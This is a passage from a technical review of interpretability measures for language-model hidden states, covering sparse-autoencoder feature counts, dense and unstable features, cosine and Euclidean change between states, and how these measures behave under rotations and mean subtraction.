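A low number of active features can be interpreted as a sign that the model has settled on one option. For example, its hidden state might activate features for several cities before it settles on "Rome" and only features for Rome afterward, so the count would fall.

On the opposite reading, many active features indicate richer content. A state that represents Rome as a capital, an ancient city and the home of the Colosseum would activate more features than one that represents only "some city". AdaptiveK builds on this reading by assigning more features to more complex text. Both readings can be right about the same position, because when the model settles on one candidate, the state may lose features for the others and gain features for details of the chosen one.

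The number of features the SAE has learned also affects the count. A concept with its own feature can activate just that one, while a rarer concept may need several general features. SAEs can also merge related concepts. Yao and colleagues describe how an SAE may learn one feature for "red" and another for "colour, except red", so that a red object activates one feature instead of two. This effect, known as feature absorption, lowers the count without changing what the hidden state represents.

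### Counts on real text

Ayonrinde plotted the number of active features per token for an SAE trained on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and found two peaks. Most tokens were close to the main peak. The lower peak, at about 10 features, came from the marker that opens every text. The marker's hidden state is always the same, so an ideal SAE could reconstruct it with a single feature.

The first position is an outlier in feature count, as it often is in norm, and should be left out of averages. It also shows that a low count doesn't always mean a decided state. The count is lowest at the opening marker, where the model hasn't read any text and many next tokens are possible. Ayonrinde explains differences in the count by how hard a state is to reconstruct. This differs from surprisal, because a common word in an unexpected place might have high surprisal and still be easy to reconstruct.

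Yao and colleagues plotted feature counts against text complexity and found a nearly linear relation that was clearer in larger models. But AdaptiveK computes the count from the complexity predicted by a probe, so the plot mainly shows that the probe's predictions are good. Those predictions correlated with GPT-4.1-mini's ratings at 0.72 on Pythia-70M and at 0.81 in the best layer of Gemma-2-2B. The hidden state evidently represents a passage's complexity in a simple form, but this doesn't establish that an SAE without the probe would activate more features for complex text.

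AdaptiveK's reconstructions are better evidence that complex passages benefit from extra features. At similar average numbers of active features, it reconstructed hidden states more accurately than seven other designs trained on the same data. However, the training set contained only 250,000 hidden states, while a standard SAE benchmark uses 500 million tokens. With so little data, guidance from a probe may help more than usual.

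The exact counts matter much less. For Gemma-2-2B, Yao and colleagues varied the steepness of the formula, which is 6 in the version above:

| Steepness | Lowest count | Highest count | Average count | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 225 | 188 | 73.8% |
| 6 | 96 | 291 | 214 | 74.3% |
| 12 | 58 | 315 | 232 | 74.2% |

Depending on the autoencoder's settings, the simplest passage could have 143 active features or 58, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. A count of 100 at some token therefore partly reflects those settings and can't be read as the number of concepts present.

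AdaptiveK's feature count also seems to reflect the passage more than the current token. In Gemma-2-9B, the count was 267 at the tenth token, 282 at the hundredth and 290 at the thousandth. The probe was trained to rate all the text up to the current token, so "of" and "Rome" in the same sentence would probably get similar counts.

### The average count as a training choice

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that some values of average L0 are wrong, although researchers often treat it as a free choice between a simpler description at lower values and a more accurate reconstruction at higher ones. They generated artificial states from five known features, each active 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. An SAE with an average L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started a second SAE from this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from the solution and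 mixed part of one feature into the other four. The mixed-in part was positive where the features tended to occur together and negative where they tended to exclude each other.

The SAE mixes correlated features because this reduces its reconstruction error. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, a trained SAE limited to 5 active features had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct features and the same limit had an error of 4.88. If one active feature can stand for parts of several correlated concepts, the number of active features no longer matches the number of concepts. Setting L0 (the number of active features) too low affected every feature. Setting it too high also caused mixing, but many features remained correct.

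The correct features of a real language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso judged L0 by two indirect signs. The first is the average absolute cosine between pairs of feature directions, which rises when features share components. The second is how well a simple classifier can perform more than 100 tasks using only a few features. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, classification was best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where the cosine rose sharply. Many publicly available SAEs have an average L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

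The cosine is better at ruling out bad values of L0 than at finding the best one, since it was nearly flat over a wide range in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. An L0 of 750 even seemed too high for some features and too low for others. JumpReLU can adjust for this because each feature has its own threshold. In the artificial test, JumpReLU's average L0 was close to the correct 11 over a wide range of penalty settings. Its counts may therefore be less arbitrary than those of a rule that fixes the average in advance.

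### Features that are active almost everywhere

Most SAE features are active at very few tokens, but some are active at 10% to 50% of them. These dense features raise the count regardless of what a token contributes to the text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied them in a public set of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In the SAE for layer 25, near the output, they found 21 dense features that promote or suppress next tokens starting with a particular letter. These made up about a fifth of that SAE's dense features, which implies roughly 105 in total. Each dense feature is active at more than 10% of tokens, so together they add at least ten to the average count.

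Dense features reflect something in the hidden states themselves that is present at a large share of tokens, and aren't simply a training error. When the researchers removed the directions of the dense features from the hidden states and trained a new SAE, hardly any dense features appeared. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect.

Many dense features form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. As a hidden state moves from one direction toward the other, one feature switches off and its partner switches on, so the count hardly changes. In layer 2, for example, one feature of a pair responded mainly to words that carry meaning, and its partner to proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". Counting active features loses this information about the kind of word, because the count doesn't depend on which of the two is active.

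Other dense features track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Some in the middle layers appear to track the current topic and stay active over long stretches, so they affect the count for many tokens. Another group lies in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Removing one pair of these features lowered output entropy, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the RMSNorm divisor fixed. This matches the mechanism that Stolfo and colleagues had described earlier for entropy neurons.

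The last two layers contain more dense features than the middle ones, so a higher count near the output may reflect preparation for the next token instead of richer content. Leaving dense features out of the count would reduce these effects. But Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of these features, so it isn't clear what else this would discard.

### Different training runs, different features

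Two SAEs trained on the same hidden states can learn different features if their weights start from different random values. To measure this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order. They considered two features the same if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. The proportions varied with the sparsity rule:

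| Rule | Average count | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

Although there are many unstable features, they add little to the count because they are rarely active. In the TopK SAEs, the average unstable feature was active at 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. With about 1,600 unstable features, roughly 3 of the 64 features active at a typical token are unstable. Removing the unstable features also had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions.

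The count can be similar across runs even if the features differ. The unstable features of different runs lay in much the same region of the space, which suggests that the SAEs divided the same information differently, so one run might use two features where another uses three. The study compared features, not the counts for individual tokens, so it doesn't show whether two runs would rank tokens in the same order by count. It would be safer to compute the count with several SAEs.

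Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well. An SAE can therefore give a count of active features, and those features can even have plausible labels, when the network has learned nothing.

### Features lost when a phrase becomes more specific

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether adding a detail to a phrase adds features and leaves the existing ones in place. If so, the state at "shovel" in "yellow shovel" should keep its features and gain some for "yellow", since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They placed 200 nouns or noun phrases in the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five adjectives one at a time. At each step they compared the features active at the noun with those active when it stood alone.

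The changes in active features didn't match human judgements of how much the meaning had changed. Bolik and colleagues conclude that, outside idealised settings, the SAE features active for a combination aren't simply the union of those active for each part. In an artificial test with known features, however, sufficiently wide SAEs did activate roughly that union when two features occurred together.

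The count can miss changes in which features are active. If a noun alone activates 60 features and an adjective removes 20 and adds 20 others, the count is 60 both times. With TopK, every new feature has to displace an old one because the number of active features is fixed. Under a threshold rule, a feature can become inactive because the model strongly suppresses it or because its score falls just below the threshold, and either change lowers the count by one.

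A second experiment casts doubt on treating features as concepts. Bolik and colleagues measured how much the features active for a category, such as "bird", overlapped with those for its members, such as "hawk" and "penguin". For most categories, the overlap had almost no correlation with how typical people consider each member. They also pooled the features from all of a word's tokens. A word split into four tokens has four chances to activate a feature, so pooled counts would be higher for long or rare words.

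### What the reconstruction leaves out

The active features never account for the whole state. The reconstructions left out 11% to 17% of the variance in the GPT-2 comparison above, and about 26% for AdaptiveK on Gemma-2-2B. The count doesn't include this remainder, so a state that the SAE reconstructs badly can look simple.

With the coordinate axes as features and a TopK rule with k = 1, the two invented states A and B both have a count of 1, but their reconstruction errors differ. The reconstruction of A is (3, 0, 0, 0), which misses 25% of A's squared length. The reconstruction of B is (2, 0, 0, 0), or the equivalent on another axis, which misses 75% of B's. Because TopK fixes the count, differences between tokens appear in the error instead, so the error may be the more useful score for TopK SAEs.

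For rules that let the count vary, one remedy is to report each token's relative error, ‖h − ĥ‖²/‖h‖², next to its count. Another is to add features in order of activation until the error falls below a set level, and use the number of features added as the score. Neither remedy corrects for an SAE with the wrong features, because its error can be smaller than that of an SAE with the right ones, as happened in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial test.

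## Change from one hidden state to the next

The fifth measure compares two hidden states instead of scoring one. Cosine change is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The two states can come from successive positions at one layer ℓ, or from successive layers at one position t:

$$C^{\mathrm{pos}}_{t,\ell}=1-\frac{h_{t,\ell}\cdot h_{t-1,\ell}}{\lVert h_{t,\ell}\rVert\,\lVert h_{t-1,\ell}\rVert},\qquad C^{\mathrm{layer}}_{t,\ell}=1-\frac{h_{t,\ell}\cdot h_{t,\ell-1}}{\lVert h_{t,\ell}\rVert\,\lVert h_{t,\ell-1}\rVert}$$

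The change across positions measures how much the state's direction differs between one token and the next. The change across layers measures how much a single layer alters the state at one token.

The invented states A = (3, 1, 1, 1) and B = (2, 2, 2, 2) have a dot product of 12 and lengths of 3.46 and 4. Their cosine is therefore 0.866, which is an angle of 30°, and their cosine change is 1 − 0.866 = 0.134. Unlike the coordinate participation ratio, cosine change doesn't depend on the choice of axes. For example, it is still 0.134 after both states are multiplied by the Hadamard matrix divided by 2.

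The change from B to A is also 0.134. With the identity as the unembedding, A has lower lens entropy than B, so the score is the same whether the move sharpens the prediction (B to A) or flattens it (A to B).

### Distance, net change and cumulative change

The Euclidean version of the measure is the distance between the two states, which is 2 for A and B. It combines a change in length with a change in direction:

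$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\big(\lVert a\rVert-\lVert b\rVert\big)^2+2\,\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\,C(a,b)$$

For A and B, the two terms are 0.29 and 3.71, so the change in direction accounts for 93% of the squared distance. Because both terms grow with the length of the states, Euclidean change needs the same corrections for layer and model as the norm does.

The Euclidean change from one layer to the next equals the length of the vector that the layer added, but the same vector turns a long state less than a short one. Adding a vector of length 10 perpendicular to the state gives a cosine change of 0.29 if the state has length 10 and 0.005 if it has length 100.

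The net change over a sequence of hidden states is the distance from the first state to the last, and the cumulative change is the sum of the distances between consecutive states. If A and B are 2 apart, moving from A to B and back gives a net change of 0 and a cumulative change of 4. Window effective rank measures how many directions the path covered, which neither of these quantities shows.

Some researchers average the hidden states over each segment of text and then compare the averages. If part of the state varies independently from token to token, averaging over 500 tokens shrinks that part by a factor of about 22, the square root of 500. The change that remains is between long segments and can't be attributed to any one token.

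### The effect of a new input token

The state at each position starts from the embedding of a different token, so it would change from one position to the next even if the layers did nothing. In the Llama family, the change before the first layer depends only on the two adjacent tokens.

This effect continues far into the network. In the passage that Lys and colleagues decoded, the layer 18 state at "musical" still represented its input word, while the state at "chord" already represented the next word. Measuring the change between these two states therefore compares a word already read with one still to come.

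In the last layers, successive states predict different words, so they should differ even in completely predictable text. For example, when a model recites the alphabet, its late states must change at every letter because each one predicts a different letter.

Cosine change across layers avoids this problem because both states belong to the same token. But a layer may change a state in many ways, such as by combining the pieces of a word or copying information from earlier positions, and only some of these changes narrow down the next token.

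### Shared means and large coordinates

Hidden states at one layer usually have a large component in common, so they all point in roughly the same direction. Researchers call such a set of states anisotropic. The shared component pushes every cosine towards 1 and hides differences between tokens. A few very large coordinates can have a similar effect, or the opposite one:

| Version of A and B | Cosine change | Euclidean distance |
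|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.134 | 2 |
| Both ten times as long | 0.134 | 20 |
| 10 added to every coordinate of both | 0.003 | 2 |
| Mean of A and B subtracted from both | 2 | 2 |
| Fifth coordinate of 100 in both | 0.0002 | 2 |
| Fifth coordinate of 100 in A, 0 in B | 0.97 | 100 |

Adding the same vector to A and B cuts their cosine change to about a fiftieth but leaves the distance between them at 2. Subtracting that vector restores the original cosine change. In practice, researchers have to estimate the shared component by averaging many states. Averaging only the two states being compared doesn't work, because subtracting that average always leaves two opposite vectors, which have a cosine change of 2.

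This correction can be large. Suppose each state is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and its own vector of length 1, and all these vectors are perpendicular to each other. The raw cosine change between any two states is then only about 0.01, even though they share nothing except the common vector. After subtracting the common vector, the change is 1.

The result also depends on which texts the mean comes from. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how the similarity between two hidden states in a text varies with the distance between them. They took 500 samples from The Pile, a large collection of English text, and subtracted from each hidden state the average over all samples at that position. They then computed an autocorrelation, which is the average dot product between states a given number of tokens apart, scaled to behave like a cosine.

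In Gemma 2 9B, the autocorrelation fell with distance but levelled off above zero, and this plateau was higher in deeper layers. Also subtracting each text's mean removed the plateau. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the positions within each text in Gemma 2 2B, the autocorrelation no longer depended on distance, and only the plateau remained. The plateau therefore comes from what all positions in a text have in common.

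This common part may be meaningful. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that a text's mean can contain information that stays relevant throughout, such as its topic. Subtracting the corpus mean keeps this information in the comparison, while subtracting the text's mean leaves only what varies within the text. The mean of a finished text also includes later tokens, so subtracting it would make a token's score depend on words the model had not yet generated.

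Subtracting a mean doesn't change the Euclidean distance, but large coordinates affect both measures. In the last row of the table, a coordinate that is large in only one state makes the pair look almost perpendicular. In models such as Mixtral-8x7B, where some instances of "and" and "of" have massive activations, the score could jump at such a word and again at the next token, even though the word is only filler.

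To limit this effect, Cagnetta and Acevedo clipped all values in each layer to between the 5th and 95th percentiles for that text. They repeated the analysis of Gemma 2 9B without clipping and found the same order of layers. But that check used averages over hundreds of texts, so a single token's score could still depend heavily on one coordinate.

### Features that persist across tokens

Neighbouring states remain similar even after centring, possibly because they share active features. Cagnetta and Acevedo tested this explanation with public sparse autoencoders for five models from the Gemma 2, Pythia, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They defined a feature's persistence as the average number of consecutive tokens for which it stays active, and measured it for the 1,000 most active features in each layer.

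In Gemma 2 2B, average persistence rose from 1.1 tokens at the first layer to 1.8 deeper in the network. A feature active at many tokens will have longer runs by chance, but this explains little of the rise. Shuffling within each text, which keeps every feature's frequency the same, left persistence between 1.1 and 1.3 at all layers.

Layers with more persistent features also had higher autocorrelations. Across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, average persistence and the autocorrelation summed over all distances had a correlation of 0.86, or 0.94 after subtracting each text's mean. The correlation was weaker in Gemma 2 9B, where the same subtraction lowered it from about 0.60 to 0.54. Any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate across layers, so these figures alone are modest evidence.

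An ablation gives more direct evidence. For 500 long runs of persistent features, Cagnetta and Acevedo removed one feature's direction from every state in the run except the last, then recomputed the similarity to that last state. The similarity fell by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and corpus. Removing a feature that was active at the start but didn't persist reduced it by at most 0.7%, and removing all active features reduced it by 44% to 68%.

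Some of this contrast may come from the size of the features. In Gemma 2 9B, the persistent feature typically made up 1.2% of a state's squared length where it was active, and the control feature 0.3%. Removing all features still had a large effect, so the active features together account for much of the similarity, even if no single one does.

Counting when features start and stop gives a noisier measure of change than the cosine does. For a typical feature, 5% to 11% of runs ended in a gap of exactly one token before the feature became active again. Such a gap can occur even when the state has barely moved, for example if a feature's score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and back when the threshold is 0.5. Ignoring one-token gaps raised average persistence by 10% to 44%, depending on the layer.

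A large change can also occur when a unit of text ends. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-block transformer on an artificial language whose 32-token sentences come from a tree of hidden symbols. Each symbol produces a pair of symbols at the level below, so symbols at successive levels cover 2, 4, 8 or more tokens. At the third token of a sentence, the state after the second block mostly represented that token and the symbol for the first two. At the fourth token, the symbol for all four tokens accounted for 99% of the state's variance.

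The model had replaced the parts with a summary of the completed group. In ordinary text, a full stop or the last word of a phrase could cause a similar change, whether or not that token determines any content.

### Euclidean movement and correct reasoning

In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) tested whether hidden states move differently in correct and incorrect answers. They compared five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with two non-reasoning models. The tests covered school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science and general academic subjects.

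Their main score, StALT, combines Euclidean change across positions with Euclidean change across layers. For an answer of T tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{StALT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}w_{t,\ell}\,\lVert h_{t,\ell}-h_{t-1,\ell}\rVert,\qquad w_{t,\ell}=\frac{e^{\lVert h_{t,\ell}-h_{t,\ell-1}\rVert/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\lVert h_{t,k}-h_{t,k-1}\rVert/\tau}}$$

with τ = 1. At each token, the layers that revise the state most get the most weight, and the score averages the weighted movement over the answer. Because the softmax uses raw lengths, a layer whose revision is longer by 10 gets about 22,000 times the weight. StALT therefore mostly measures movement at one layer per token. Varying τ confirms this, because in four of the five reasoning models the AUROC barely changed between the limit of choosing a single layer and τ = 10.

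The table gives AUROCs for the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Euclidean change and cosine similarity are simple averages over pairs of successive positions. The final column gives the AUROC for cosine change, calculated as one minus the AUROC for cosine similarity.

| Model | Shorter answer | StALT | Euclidean change | Cosine similarity | Cosine change |
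|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (non-reasoning) | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

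Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement rather than its direction, because the cosine scores were much lower on reasoning models. On the two non-reasoning models, the cosine did better than StALT. They attribute this to broad regularities in direction that remain informative without the pattern specific to reasoning.

But an AUROC of 0.16 means that the score separates the two groups well in the opposite direction. Furuya and Tanimura describe these variants as replacing distance with cosine similarity, which falls as movement rises. If the published values use similarity, subtracting each AUROC from 1 makes cosine change about as good as Euclidean change in every model on GSM8K. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the reversed values for the Qwen3 models are 0.64 to 0.67, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 for Euclidean change, so vector length may add a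 little information there.

The reversal also explains the exceptions, since the results differ between models rather than between cosine and distance. By both measures, correct answers involved more movement in the reasoning models and less in the two non-reasoning models. A rule that more movement indicates better reasoning would therefore fail on the non-reasoning models.

StALT outperforms simple Euclidean change on MATH-500 by up to 9 percentage points of AUROC in the reasoning models and 17 in the non-reasoning ones, but this advantage may be an unintended effect of normalisation. Furuya and Tanimura extracted the states with Hugging Face's library, and for some model families the last entry in its list of hidden states is already normalised. If they used that entry unchanged, the difference between it and the raw state before it could be the largest revision at many tokens, so StALT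 would select the last layer. Normalised states have nearly constant length, so the distance between them depends almost entirely on their cosine similarity.

Shorter answers were more often correct, and answer length predicted correctness about as well as movement did. Furuya and Tanimura grouped Qwen3-4B's answers to MATH-500 by length and found that StALT still predicted correctness within the groups. This result makes it unlikely that StALT measures only length, although the groups were coarse.

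They also changed how much reasoning Qwen3-4B had to do. On 472 mathematics problems with integer answers, StALT was lowest in the base model, higher in the reasoning-trained model with its thinking mode off, and highest with thinking on. Including worked solutions in the prompt lowered StALT for both correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on such solutions also lowered it, while accuracy improved slightly.

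These results fit the idea that movement reflects reasoning, but every intervention also changed the text. Worked steps with many symbols and short lines produce different transitions between tokens than fluent prose does. Furuya and Tanimura leave out the embedding layer because its changes reflect the token's identity, but later layers also carry that identity. The pattern also broke down on graduate-level science questions, where StALT was highest with thinking off. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that recalling knowledge lowers the average movement in long answers.

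### Movement between long segments

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, measured slower changes. They divided each reasoning trace into segments of 500 tokens, averaged the hidden states within each segment, and computed three scores from the averages. They tested three reasoning models with about 14 billion parameters on graduate-level science, competition mathematics and route planning, with five traces per problem. The AUROCs below are averages over models and tests:

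| Score | Calculation | AUROC | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net change | Distance from first to last segment, divided by the number of segments | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Cumulative change | Sum of distances between successive segments | 0.74, after reversing its sign | −0.38 |
| Aligned change | Average cosine between each step and the overall displacement | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Correct traces ended farther from where they started, relative to their number of segments, and took a shorter, more direct path. For comparison, the size of changes across layers gave an AUROC of 0.58, the angle of those changes gave 0.67, and the entropy of the first answer token gave 0.44.

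The negative result for cumulative change can be consistent with StALT being higher for correct answers, because StALT is an average per token and cumulative change is a sum. A trace twice as long has about twice the cumulative change if its states keep moving at the same pace. Averaging over 500 tokens also removes most of the local movement that StALT measures.

All three scores favour short traces. Net change divides by the number of segments. Aligned change is 1 for a trace with two segments, because the only step is the overall displacement. If the steps are perpendicular and equally long, aligned change is 1/√n for n steps, or 0.5 for 4 steps and 0.2 for 25. A long trace would therefore look less direct even if its reasoning were no worse.

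The results for unfinished traces are less vulnerable to this objection. When Vilas and colleagues used only the first 4,000 tokens, net and cumulative change could still reach AUROCs above 0.6, although most of the difference in final length arose later. They also trained a small classifier on the scores after 2,000 tokens to pick one of five traces to continue. This was on average 2.1 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote over five complete traces and used 61% fewer tokens. Movement early in a trace evidently contains some information about the eventual answer, but each score covers thousands of tokens.

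### Testing whether movement indicates a decision

An association between movement and correct answers doesn't show that the model makes a decision at the tokens where its state moves most. The timing makes this doubtful. If several cities were likely after "the city of", random sampling selected "Rome" after the model computed the state at "of" and before it computed the state at "Rome", so the state at "Rome" only reflects the result.

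The model may have settled on Rome before both states, just as Llama-3.1-70B often settled on its topics early in the experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey. A feature for the city might then persist through both states and make the change between them smaller. The change can therefore be small even when the model has made a decision, just as it is large without one in the alphabet example.

A useful control would compare the same pair of tokens in two contexts. In "The Colosseum is in the city of Rome", the earlier text already determines the city, whereas in "For their next conference they chose the city of Rome", other cities would fit and the later text depends on which one is chosen. Both contexts contain "of" followed by "Rome", so those two words can't explain a difference in how the hidden state moves from one to the other. The comparison would need many such pairs, a mean estimated from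 other texts, and a check that no single coordinate produces the result.

Surprise would still be a confound, because "Rome" is less probable in the second context and improbable words affect the state that follows. A stricter test would also match the token's probability. For example, the main alternative to "large" could be "big" in a description of a parcel, where the choice hardly matters, and "small" in an order for a shirt, where it does. If "large" had the same probability in both contexts but the hidden state moved more in the shirt order, that would be better evidence that movement depends on how much the choice matters.

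The experimenter would also have to check which word choices matter by substituting the alternative word, sampling several continuations from each version and comparing their content. To test causation, the experimenter could then partly reverse the change in the hidden state at "large" while the model runs, and see whether the continuations become more like those after "small".

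## Which relations between the measures follow from their formulas

Two measures may rise and fall together across many tokens because of how the model behaves or only because their formulas overlap. One way to distinguish these explanations is to alter the hidden states in a way that must leave one measure unchanged and check whether the other changes. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) applies this idea experimentally by altering a network's hidden coordinates while keeping its input and output fixed, so any change in a statistic must come from the choice of coordinates.

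### What leaves each measure unchanged

The table covers four alterations. Rescaling multiplies a state by a positive number. Rotating applies the same rotation to all the states, and rotates the unembedding and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to match, so the predictions stay the same. Subtracting the mean removes the average state over many positions from every state. Changing the unembedding does not change the states.

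| Measure | Rescaling the state | Rotating the coordinates | Subtracting the mean | Changing the unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens entropy, with RMSNorm | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | Changes |
| Norm | Changes | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |
| Coordinate participation ratio | Unchanged | Changes | Changes | Unchanged |
| Window effective rank, uncentred | Unchanged if all states share one factor | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |
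| Window effective rank, centred | Unchanged if all states share one factor | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Feature count | Usually changes | Unchanged | Usually changes | Unchanged |
| Cosine change | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |

Two entries for lens entropy come from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), who proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. They show that rescaling a single input does not change RMSNorm's output, but shifting the whole dataset does. The same is true of LayerNorm.

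A hidden state is a length multiplied by a direction. The norm depends only on the length, while lens entropy, the coordinate participation ratio and cosine change depend only on the direction. Any length can go with any direction, so the formulas don't determine whether the norm correlates positively or negatively with these three measures. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) extends this argument to norms across layers. In a model with an extra multiplier between layers, each layer's states could be rescaled by their own factor without changing the logits, so the predictions alone don't determine how norms grow from layer to layer. Ordinary pre-norm models lack this multiplier, so the argument doesn't cover them.

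The separation between length and direction fails if a researcher leaves out the final normalisation. Let r be the length of the state and aᵥ the logit of token v at length 1. Then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial r}=-r\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a)$$

where the variance is over tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It can't be negative, so lengthening a state without turning it can never raise the entropy. Zhang and colleagues, who treat length as a signal of reasoning, write their layer output entropy without normalisation. If their code follows the formula, some negative relation between that entropy and the norm is built in.

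The feature count depends on both the state's length and its direction. Under a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, the scores (5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) give one active feature. If the encoder has no offsets, making the state ten times as long gives (50, 1, 1, 1) and four active features. A threshold can therefore produce a positive correlation between length and count even if longer states don't have richer content. Some SAEs avoid this. For example, *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of robotics models, subtracts an offset and the coordinate mean from each state and rescales the result to length 1 before encoding it.

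### Rotations of a working model

*SliceGPT* (2024) proves that any rotation of the residual stream in a transformer with RMSNorm leaves the output unchanged if the weights are rotated to match. RMSNorm's gains must first be moved into the neighbouring weight matrices. LayerNorm needs a further conversion because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

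*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used such rotations to store Llama 2 models with 4-bit numbers, which is difficult when the hidden states have large outlier coordinates. The method multiplies the hidden states by a Hadamard matrix with randomly chosen signs and adjusts the weights so that the model's output stays the same, apart from rounding. The paper plots the feed-forward inputs at the tenth layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, where the rotation removed the outliers.

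However, a rotation can take the coordinate participation ratio from its minimum to its maximum. A state with one non-zero coordinate out of 4,096 has a ratio of 1. After a Hadamard rotation, all its coordinates have the same magnitude and the ratio is 4,096, compared with about 1,366 for a random direction. Tokens with massive activations could therefore go from the most concentrated in a text to the least concentrated while every prediction stays the same.

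Rotation doesn't change cosines, but *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) objects that other invertible transformations can change them while also preserving predictions. This can happen at a softmax layer without normalisation. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) applied 100 random transformations to 1,000 artificial states and adjusted the output weights to compensate. No probability changed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

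In a transformer, normalisation removes most of this freedom. Stretching states along one axis changes each state's length by an amount that depends on the state's direction, so the weights after the normalisation can't undo the change for every state. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) accordingly restricts its version of the argument to rotations and reflections, which preserve cosines. The objection is therefore weaker for transformer hidden states than for the small models in *Gauge Freedom*, which notes in its discussion that normalisation may matter.

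### Cosine change and the rank of two states

For two states of length 1 with cosine c, the Gram matrix and its eigenvalues are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda_1=1+c,\quad\lambda_2=1-c$$

The uncentred window participation ratio is then

$$R_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2}=\frac{4}{2+2c^2}=\frac{2}{1+c^2}$$

Cosine change is 1 − c, so cosine change and the participation ratio are both functions of the cosine c. A and B have a cosine of 0.866, which gives a participation ratio of 2/1.75, or 1.14.

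| Cosine | Cosine change | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.866 | 0.134 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 |

When all the cosines are positive, as is usual for raw hidden states, the two scores rank pairs of states in the same order, so their rank correlation is exactly 1. Subtracting a corpus mean can make some cosines negative, and the two scores rank those pairs in opposite orders, because opposite states lie along a single line. The entropy form of effective rank behaves the same way, since it also depends only on c².

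If the states have different lengths a and b, the ratio becomes

$$R_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{(a^2+b^2)^2}{a^4+b^4+2a^2b^2c^2}$$

and a very long state pulls it towards 1 whatever the angle. Rank at window two then mixes cosine change with the ratio of the two norms.

Longer windows add information that successive cosines lack. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) expresses the participation ratio through the similarities between all pairs of states. For w states of length 1, that expression reduces to

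$$R_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{w}{1+(w-1)\,\overline{c^2}}$$

where the bar denotes the average over all pairs of different positions. Only 9 of the 45 pairs in a window of ten are successive. If the states alternate between two perpendicular directions, every cosine change is 1 and the participation ratio is 2. If all ten states are perpendicular to each other, every cosine change is still 1, but the ratio is 10. A longer window can therefore distinguish a model that returns to earlier states from one that keeps moving to new ones.

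### Squared norm and feature activations

Let b be the SAE's offset, dᵢ its feature directions, each of length 1, and zᵢ their activations. If the reconstruction is exact, then

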